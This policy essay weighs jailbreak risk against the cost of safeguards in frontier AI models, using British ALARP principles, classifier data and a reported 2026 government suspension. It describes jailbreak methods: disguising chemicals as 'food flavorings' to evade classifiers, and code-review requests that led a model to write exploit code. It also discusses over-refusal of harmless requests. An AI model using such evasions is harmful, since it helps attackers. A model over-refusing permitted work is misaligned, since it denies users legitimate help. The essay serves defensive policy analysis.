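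Clymer and colleagues also account for safeguards that fail after release. The red team keeps attacking the model and looking for jailbreaks online, and the developer updates its risk estimate as the team finds new ones. If the estimate is on track to exceed a set limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appeared suddenly, but the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still had to do the rest of the work for an attack. A month would be far too slow for an attack that needs only a few answers and a few days, and the researchers leave that problem open.

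The method's main weakness is that red-team results measure only how long the safeguards delay an attacker. Tests of the model's abilities help to estimate how much it could help attackers if it had no safeguards, but experts must still judge how many people will try, how long they will persist, how often they would succeed without AI and how much damage they would do. The example also assumes that attackers make a fixed number of independent attempts each year and that the model affects the risk only by saving them time. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and admit that some of their assumptions are false, though they say that a developer can make all of them cautious.

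The example also leaves out the well-resourced attackers Anthropic worries about. A developer that followed it faithfully could therefore show that the risk from novices was low and still have a dangerous model.

### What experts expect

Nobody can observe how often AI causes epidemics, so the main alternative is to ask people who know the subject. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

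The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. This estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Part of that condition has probably already been met, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models up to 90% better than human experts at such troubleshooting.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the experts also thought two safeguards together could bring the risk "back close to baseline". The first was to keep the most capable models' weights private and protect those models against jailbreaks. The second was for major economies to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. The result therefore does not show what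 jailbreak safeguards would achieve alone, and no single developer could put both measures in place.

An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, valued at £1.5 billion at the same £1.25 million per death. If that is roughly right, society should be willing to spend a great deal on prevention. But the figure covers every language model, and a developer deciding whether to fix one jailbreak would need to know its own share of the risk, which the survey did not estimate. The survey also sets only a minimum number of deaths, so it does not distinguish an epidemic that kills 100,000 people from one that kills 10 million, which would be a hundred times worse.

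Experience will not soon show whether the experts were right, because ten years without such an epidemic would be likely under either estimate. The chance is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%.

Numbers like these may still be better than none. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which examines lone attackers who try to start epidemics, argues for using numbers because they show how uncertain an estimate is and which assumptions the experts disagree about. An estimate of ten attempts a year is easier to correct than a claim that the risk is "low".

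### How much error the weighing can bear

Estimates of industrial accidents can also be wrong by a factor of ten or more, yet British regulators found ALARP workable. So uncertainty alone is not a reason to give up on weighing the risk of jailbreaks, though a large enough error could be.

Suppose the best estimate is that a safeguard would prevent £10 million of harm a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must adopt it unless it costs more than £100 million a year. The true benefit could be higher or lower than the estimate:

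| The estimate could be wrong, either way, by a factor of | Clearly required if it costs less than | Clearly refusable only if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | £33 million | £300 million |
| 10 | £10 million | £1 billion |
| 100 | £1 million | £10 billion |
| 1,000 | £100,000 | £100 billion |

Uncertainty counts against the developer, so the developer could refuse a safeguard only if it cost more than the figure in the last column. With a tenfold error, the calculation would require a stronger classifier in most cases, but might let the developer keep selling a model that earned several billion pounds a year. With a hundredfold error, it would require nearly every safeguard short of withdrawing an extremely profitable model, so there would be little point in calculating the cost.

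For serious misuse, then, weighing risk against cost stops being useful when the estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 100 in either direction. When the harm is small, the weighing can still be useful with larger errors. If the best estimate of a fix's benefit were £10,000 a year, the developer could reject the fix if it cost more than £10 million, even if that estimate were a hundred times too low.

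Whether an estimate is likely to be that bad depends on the errors in its four links. If each link could be wrong by a factor of three and the errors were unrelated, some would cancel out, and the combined error would typically be about ninefold. If each could be wrong by a factor of ten, the combined error would typically be about a hundredfold, or 10,000-fold if all four were wrong in the same direction. Estimates for ordinary fraud and hacking may be close to the threefold case, since these crimes happen often enough for developers to check their estimates against events. Estimates for biological catastrophe are closer to the tenfold case, at or beyond the point where the calculation stops being useful.

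Because attackers adapt, the risk estimate has an error that more data would not remove. A type of valve will probably fail about as often next year as it did last year, whereas a model that nobody has jailbroken for six months may be jailbroken tomorrow, and then again by everyone who copies the method. A developer should therefore give little weight to a long record without incidents and more weight to how quickly it could notice and fix a new jailbreak, which it can test in advance. It would also have to repeat its estimate far more often than a chemical plant does.

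A developer can usefully compare some safeguards even when its risk estimates contain very large errors. If two safeguards would slow down the same attackers, the number of attempts and the harm from each success affect both equally, so the developer can use red-team tests to rank them by how much harm they prevent without knowing either figure. Those tests don't establish when the developer may stop adding safeguards. For biological misuse, it would have to base that decision mainly on good practice and HSE's precaution rule.

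## What further safeguards cost, and when the cost is grossly disproportionate

Developers know much more about what a safeguard costs than about how much harm it prevents, at least for the part of the cost they pay themselves. A developer that wants to reduce the risk of jailbreaks further has six main options. They run very roughly from cheapest to dearest for the developer:

| Measure | Main cost | Who pays most of it |
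|---|---|---|
| Better classifiers | Research, testing and a little more computing | The developer |
| A wider safety margin | More harmless requests blocked | Users |
| More monitoring staff | Wages, and some loss of privacy | The developer, and users whose conversations staff read |
| Identity checks | Verification systems, delay and lost customers | The developer, and users who can't or won't prove who they are |
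| Access for vetted users only | Manual vetting and lost sales | Everyone outside the programme |
| Withdrawal | All of the model's income and uses | The developer and every user |

The order would be different for users. A wider safety margin costs a developer little to set up, but it can remove most of the model's value for a biologist.

### Better classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed costs for its Constitutional Classifiers. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content that a language model uses to generate training examples. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. In the original design, one classifier read the user's request, and another read the model's answer as it was generated and could stop it midway.

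For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got the model to answer all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

But that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then built a lighter version that blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. The low refusal figure therefore comes from a different version of the system than the 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak.

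The safeguard did less well in a public contest soon afterward. According to Anthropic's web post about the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a protected model over a week that February, and one entry was a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes, which is very little for learning that a safeguard can fail.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the system that replaced this first one. Attackers had learned to exploit the fact that separate classifiers checked the request and the answer. For example, they told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request. The new "exchange" classifier reads the request and answer together, which makes this trick harder but costs 50% more to run.

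To bring the cost down, Anthropic added a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of the work. It checks all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to the expensive classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

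| System | Computing cost, with the 2025 design as 100 | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version requires about 1% extra computing. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak.

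The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the evidence for it depends on a single high-risk jailbreak. If the final version were no stronger than the 2025 design, there would still be about a 12% chance that testers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks in the third version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

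The improvement for ordinary users is also smaller than the 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own copy of the 2025 design, it refused 0.073% of ordinary traffic, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third.

Even when attackers get past a classifier, it can reduce harm by forcing them to disguise their requests, which can make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such disguises on a test of advanced science, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. But Timm and colleagues warn that, in recent research, this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable.

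The 1% figure leaves out the cost of building the system. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested took more than a year of repeated improvement. A competitor starting now could copy published methods, but staff time and delay would probably still be a far larger burden than computing.

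In early 2025, the classifiers added 24% to running costs, and a developer might have had a good case for refusing them. Under ALARP, that developer would have had to reconsider a year later. In a note for inspectors, since withdrawn, HSE expected companies to adopt new technology unless they could show "unequivocally" that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

### A wider safety margin

A developer can also make an existing classifier more cautious. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

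For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power supply | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block everything for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
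| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, studying malware | Allow, with some mistakes |

The safety margin lies mostly in the low-risk category and extends into the benign one. Narrowing it would help a programmer whose debugging keeps triggering the classifier, but not penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and find weak points. Anthropic deliberately blocks their work and says it will continue to until it can better restrict access to people it trusts.

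Since the August update, Fable 5 has answered far more everyday health questions. But it still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, so Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that users had also seen harmless requests set off the safeguards, sometimes stopping a session mid-task.

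When a safeguard wrongly flags a harmless request, passing it to a weaker model does less harm than refusing it. A student who asks about cell division loses very little if Opus 5 answers instead, but a drug designer who needs the stronger model may lose nearly all of its benefit.

A classifier should also sometimes be compared with the realistic alternative rather than with a perfectly accurate classifier. Anthropic says its alternative in June was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it improved the biology safeguards. Compared with that delay, the wide margin was much better for programmers and lawyers, and it left biologists hardly worse off.

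### Staff, identity checks and vetted access

Human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases that automated systems handle poorly. But they are slow, it is hard to hire enough of them, and they may read private conversations, as *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) points out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, published the paper.

Some monitoring doesn't intrude on users. In June, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also pays outside firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details. Measures like these block no harmless requests, and the developer pays nearly all of their cost, so ALARP should require them more readily than a wider margin with the same benefit.

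Identity checks let a developer treat two people differently when they send the same request. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as moving from restricting what its models can do to verifying who uses them. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, its classifiers refuse approved defenders less often.

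The developer pays for the checks and loses customers who quit halfway through. Users spend time on the checks and give up some privacy, and some honest people will lack the right documents or an employer to vouch for them. But having no checks can also hurt a developer. When export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.

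Limiting the riskiest abilities to vetted users goes a step further, because everyone else gets no access to them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In an earlier report on its safeguards, Anthropic said that it manually vets users whom it exempts from its classifiers. The vetting covers whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they follow Anthropic's policies, and how well they protect their own systems, which matters because a vetted account is worth stealing.

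Manual vetting takes time, and people lose out while they wait. Two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to weaker models for now. It had only just enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists, which it was developing with the US government.

Vetted access works best combined with a wide safety margin. The margin restricts unvetted users, and vetting exempts many of the people it would hurt most. A developer that offered both could justify a much wider margin than one that treated a hospital's security team like an anonymous user. The combination still fails people who have good reasons for access but no institution behind them, such as independent security researchers.

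### A worked example

For an attack that could kill many people, HSE's calculation of a safeguard's benefit comes down to:

**yearly benefit = cut in annual probability × deaths × value of preventing one death**

Suppose a safeguard reduces the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, and we value preventing one death at £2 million, a round number for illustration. HSE's draft checklist used £1.25 million in 2004, and HSE says the value should rise with living standards.

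If the safeguard cuts the chance of the attack by 1 in 1,000 a year, its benefit is

**1/1,000 × 100,000 × £2 million = £200 million a year**

With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must adopt the safeguard unless it costs more than £2 billion a year. If it cuts the chance by only 1 in 100,000, the benefit is £2 million and the limit is £20 million.

| Cut in annual probability | Yearly benefit | Spending limit, factor of 2 | Spending limit, factor of 10 |
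|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £200 million | £400 million | £2 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | £20 million | £40 million | £200 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | £2 million | £4 million | £20 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £200,000 | £400,000 | £2 million |

Raising the factor from 2 to 10 makes the limit five times as high, while going from the bottom row to the top makes it a thousand times as high. Whether "gross" should mean two or ten is therefore the smaller uncertainty. For a catastrophe like this one, the answer depends mainly on the probability, which nobody can measure well.

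HSE tells companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, particularly when they want to show that a measure is not reasonably practicable. A developer can do this by running the calculation backwards to find the smallest cut in probability that would make a safeguard compulsory:

**break-even cut = yearly cost ÷ (disproportion factor × deaths × value of preventing one death)**

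A hypothetical developer spends £1 billion a year running its models and would lose £5 billion a year by withdrawing them. With a factor of 10, the denominator is £2 trillion.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Compulsory if it cuts the annual probability by at least |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, at 1% of computing | £10 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Its 2025 classifiers, at 23.7% | £237 million | about 1 in 8,400 |
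| Withdrawal | £5 billion | 1 in 400 |

The developer now only has to judge whether the figure is above or below a known threshold, which is much easier than estimating the figure itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected more capable language models to raise the annual chance of such an epidemic by 1.2 percentage points. The 2026 classifiers would be compulsory if they removed one part in 2,400 of that increase. A developer would find it very hard to show that they remove less than that, unless nearly every attacker could switch to another model.

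Withdrawal would have to remove about a fifth of the increase. Withdrawing the most capable model in the world might remove that much, or it might remove far less. The arithmetic can therefore be used to decide whether a cheap classifier is justified even when the risk estimate is very poor, but not whether to withdraw a profitable model.

Each benefit also lasts only as long as the safeguard works. If attackers learn to beat a new classifier after three months, a yearly benefit of £200 million falls to £50 million. A developer should therefore count the cost of maintaining the classifier.

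### Whose losses count?

The example counts only the developer's money, as HSE's draft checklist requires. For a wider safety margin, that choice can reverse the answer.

Suppose a wider margin would prevent £2 million of expected harm a year, so the limit is £20 million with a factor of 10. The developer would lose £1 million in cancelled subscriptions, and 100,000 scientists and security workers would each lose ten hours, worth £30 an hour, or £30 million in all. The developer may refuse the margin if everyone's losses count, because they total £31 million, but must adopt it if only its own losses count.

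HSE's rule on transferred risk covers some losses to other people. The agency's withdrawn note gives the example of a site that stores a dangerous substance in drums rather than in bulk. This makes the neighbours safer but puts the workers who change the drums in more danger, so the company has to subtract the workers' added risk from the benefit.

This rule handles lost defensive work fairly well. If a block on security questions prevents £20 million of harm from misuse but exposes hospitals to £15 million of harm from ordinary hackers, its net benefit is £5 million, and the limit falls from £200 million to £50 million. If the harm to hospitals were more than £20 million, the block would make people less safe, and no disproportion factor could justify it.

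Delayed medical research is harder to classify. If a safeguard delays a drug by a year and a patient dies as a result, the loss is real, but the safeguard did not cause the disease. An inspector could therefore reasonably treat the delay as a lost benefit and not count it.

If a government did decide to count users' losses, it probably shouldn't weigh them the same way as the developer's costs. The law makes a company spend several times the benefit on safety because the company creates the risk. A doctor who loses access has created no risk, so it is harder to justify making her bear a loss ten times as large as the harm prevented. A regulator could apply the disproportion factor only to the developer's costs and weigh users' losses one for one against the benefit.

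Developers might exaggerate users' losses. They lose income from every customer they block, so a developer that wants looser safeguards has a reason to cite the doctor's loss. HSE has dealt with a similar problem by rejecting costs that a company has inflated beyond what an adequate measure needs. An equivalent rule for AI would count only losses that the developer could not avoid by offering a weaker model or vetted access. Anthropic could then count the drug designer's loss only until it could reasonably have vetted her.

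### When good practice settles the question

Because the probability is so uncertain, comparing safeguards with good practice may settle more cases than calculating costs and risks. Under HSE's note, where good practice fully deals with a risk, a company need not work out the costs and remaining risk itself, because the people who established the practice have already considered them. It only has to show that the practice is relevant and up to date.

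FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards could fill this role for jailbreaks. It lists common jailbreak techniques and ways to combine them into more than 100 million attacks. A model meets the standard if none of the known or easily found attacks among these can reliably get it to give practical help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it in July 2026.

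FAR.AI built the standard from publicly described defences that several leading developers already use. Timm and colleagues recommend five ways to meet it:

- monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers
- monitor the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does
- filter requests and answers with separate systems that can read common codes
- train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's
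- test combinations of jailbreaks as well as single ones.

A regulator that adopted this standard could ask the developer of a failing model why it had not done what its competitors do, without needing to know the chance of an epidemic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could also require the standard when they buy AI systems.

The obvious objection is that an industry can set its own low norm. If the law requires only defences that developers already use, each developer has a reason not to invent an expensive new one, since it might become compulsory. Existing practice may also not have been designed for the worst risks. HSE admits in its note that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public.

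The Minimal Standard has a similar weakness. It leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, so a developer could meet it and still have a model that a skilled team can break, as the contrasting results for GPT-5.5 suggest. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the standard does not guarantee a secure model.

The objection is weaker than it would be if developers had written the standard themselves. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, it based the standard on the defences of the stronger companies rather than the average one, and it plans to raise the standard as attacks improve. Under ALARP, a developer that met the standard would still have to consider further measures against adaptive attacks and any other danger the standard does not cover.

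Open-weight models need different safeguards, because most of those FAR.AI recommends would stop working as soon as a user downloaded the model. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that users can restore the missing knowledge by supplying it in a prompt or training the model further. Removing too much would also make the model worse at medicine and security.

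GovAI pointed out that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards, which would make it hard to set a standard even for closed models. A regulator could easily require every developer to have a classifier, but would struggle to say how good it must be.

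## How governments have judged jailbreak risk so far

The US government is the only one known to have taken a public AI model offline over a jailbreak. The Commerce Department restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released it. Officials had to decide quickly whether the risk that remained despite the model's safeguards was tolerable, which is the kind of decision ALARP is meant to guide.

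### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said officials had warned Anthropic that its launch would be the first test of the order.

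Within days, researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, reported getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

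On Friday, 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic and asked it to take Fable 5 down. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for not complying. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

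According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's legal basis included a rule that lets the department demand a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely is not an export.

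### Two accounts of the risk

Officials gave reporters two reasons for the order, the first of which was the jailbreak. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official described alarm at another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos. Officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Since the two models are the same underneath, both accounts may describe the same finding.

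The second reason was Anthropic's response. Officials had asked the company to pause the release, but it did not. A senior official blamed its "recklessness", and officials in several departments felt it could have avoided export controls by taking their concerns more seriously.

Anthropic disputes both points. It said Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A source close to the company told FOX Business that the first call was no more informative, that officials simply asked Anthropic to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

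Anthropic also relied on its finding that weaker models could write the same demonstration of an attack. The models that found the same flaws included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The think tank R Street objected that the government had placed no similar controls on GPT-5.5, even though the technique also worked on it.

Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question. It named the models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could check its result, while the administration published nothing. But Anthropic showed only that what Amazon's researchers got out of the model was nothing special. Officials feared what someone else could get by the same method, and the researchers had still shown that the method could bypass the model's safeguards.

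Anthropic partly answers this by saying that the technique reached only the buffer of probably harmless requests and exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It has not said how hard its testers tried to push the technique further, but it reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair account of CAISI's view, it is hard to reconcile with a jailbreak that unlocked all of the model's abilities.

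Whether Anthropic responded promptly is harder to judge, because unnamed people on each side contradict each other.

### The terms of return

The Commerce Department loosened the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), they included over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

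By then, Anthropic had its new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Lutnick set out the government's terms in a letter seen by Reuters. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

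Anthropic also published its own, more specific list of promises:

- give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and share the fixes so that they can test them
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work with the government and competitors on a voluntary standard for the industry.

Nearly all of these terms concern cooperation, and none sets a level of risk. Neither side has said that the 99% figure was a condition of return, or what figure would have been too low. The figure also measures performance against only one known technique, so it is a poor guide to how the model would handle the next one. Another developer could learn from the episode that it should cooperate, but not how robust its safeguards have to be.

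### The decision as an ALARP question

An inspector applying ALARP would have started with the risk. The public record contains no estimate of how likely foreign intelligence services were to use the jailbreak, how much it would have helped them or what damage they could have done. How much it would have helped them matters most. If weaker models could do everything the jailbreak allowed, suspending Fable 5 prevented almost no harm, and a disproportion factor of 10 would barely change the calculation. If officials were right that the jailbreak opened up the model's full abilities, a few weeks offline might have been easy to justify. The decision therefore depended largely on how much the jailbreak added to what weaker models could do, a factual question that CAISI was equipped to investigate, probably within days.

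Next, the inspector would have asked what else the company could do. There were several options short of a complete shutdown:

- Anthropic could have sent all hacking questions to a weaker model while it trained the new classifier, as it had done with nearly all biology questions at launch.
- The Commerce Department could have restricted access only from countries such as China and Russia, though spies can disguise their location.
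- It could have exempted vetted organisations from the beginning, as it did for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

Any of these might have been inadequate, but neither side has published a comparison. According to press accounts, before officials issued the order, they asked Anthropic to pause or withdraw the model and, they say, to fix the problem.

The official who spoke to Axios also suggested that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Such a delay is a sensible way to reduce residual risk, since a jailbreak does less damage if its likely targets are harder to attack. But the published terms for the model's return don't mention government security, so outsiders can't tell whether it affected the timing.

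Nobody appears to have published a total cost for the suspension. Anthropic said the government had recalled a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". One customer, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government because its Canadian programmers had lost access. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It had reason to use strong language, since courts rarely grant an urgent injunction without irreparable harm. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether the government had the power to recall the product.

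The suspension also created safety risks. The order interrupted the British AISI's evaluation of the models. Organisations using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks. Under HSE's rule on transferred risk, an inspector would have to subtract at least some of this added risk from the benefit of the suspension. HSE's draft checklist would exclude the San Jose company's lost business, because a duty holder may count only its own costs.

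Finally, the inspector would have compared the cost with the risk. The Commerce Department has published no test for doing this. Its phrase "unacceptable risk of diversion" does not mention cost, so it works more like a limit on risk that applies regardless of cost. Nobody outside the government knows where that limit is.

Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would be true if the standard ruled out even narrow jailbreaks, because every model has them. But officials never said that this was the standard. They may have meant a narrower rule, for example that a developer must act at once when a credible partner reports a jailbreak in a model that is unusually good at hacking. Other companies might reasonably accept that rule, but they can't follow it unless someone writes it down.

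A decision this fast would not be unusual in Britain. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can stop it immediately, without a cost-benefit analysis. But the inspector has to specify what creates the risk, and the company can appeal to a tribunal. Anthropic says the letter it received did not identify a specific concern.

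### A proposal for a standing process

In an article CNAS published while Fable 5 was still offline, Hayum blames the crisis on the lack of an established process. He proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, run one permanently. They would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, judge how severe it is and decide when it is safe to publish. They would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

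Hayum would judge severity along four axes. The last column applies them to Amazon's jailbreak, using what is publicly known.

| Axis | What it measures | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether it works for one request, many in one field, or many across several fields | Disputed: narrow according to Anthropic, but officials said it opened the model's full hacking abilities |
| Depth | Whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out by itself | Unclear |
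| Unlocks | How dangerous the resulting help is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere | Low on Anthropic's evidence |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Found by a few companies, though Anthropic's public description gave away the basic idea |

These axes overlap with the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic published soon afterwards. Depth is a useful addition, because a jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer is much less worrying than one that lets the model spend hours breaking into a network.

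The government would then match its response to the severity of the jailbreak. In less serious cases, the developer might only have to patch it. In more serious cases, the developer might have to correct its safeguards more broadly, limit access to people who have verified their identity, or end public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

In June, this process would have been most useful for testing the jailbreak on other models. Anthropic ran that test itself and got a result that favoured Anthropic. If CAISI had run it and published the result before anyone shut the model down, the two sides would have had much less to argue about.

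The proposal would supply only part of an ALARP judgment. Hayum does not say how to combine the four axes, how severe a jailbreak must be before the public loses access, or how to weigh the burden of a response. Suppose two jailbreaks are equally severe, but the developer can close one with a small patch and the other only by blocking all questions about software security. The four axes would treat them alike, whereas under ALARP the developer might have to close the first and be allowed to leave the second partly open.

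### The June executive order and GPT-5.6

The US government has been building a different process under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

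This is a capability threshold, and it triggers a review rather than any particular safeguard. The order does not mention jailbreaks or how much residual risk is tolerable. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used its separate powers over exports to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

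In late June, two White House offices turned to OpenAI and asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number of approved companies at around 20. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company considered the process not quite optimal.

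The limits lasted about two weeks. After CAISI did more testing and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, the company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A source described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disagreed, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

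Unlike Fable 5, GPT-5.6 faced limits before anyone had publicly reported a jailbreak of it. The limits probably caused less disruption too, because customers had not yet come to rely on the model. That is a reason to prefer reviews before release, even though testers will miss some jailbreaks that the public later finds. But officials did not publish what CAISI tested or what result would have kept the model off the market, so this case, like the first, did not establish a standard.

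The White House finished its voluntary framework in August but kept it secret. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites people briefed on the framework, who said it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open models, though anyone can remove their safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the questions no outsider could answer.

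Governments may have good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since a published test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Those reasons don't apply to the standard for judging the results. British regulators, for example, publish how they weigh risk against cost, but not the security plans of nuclear sites.

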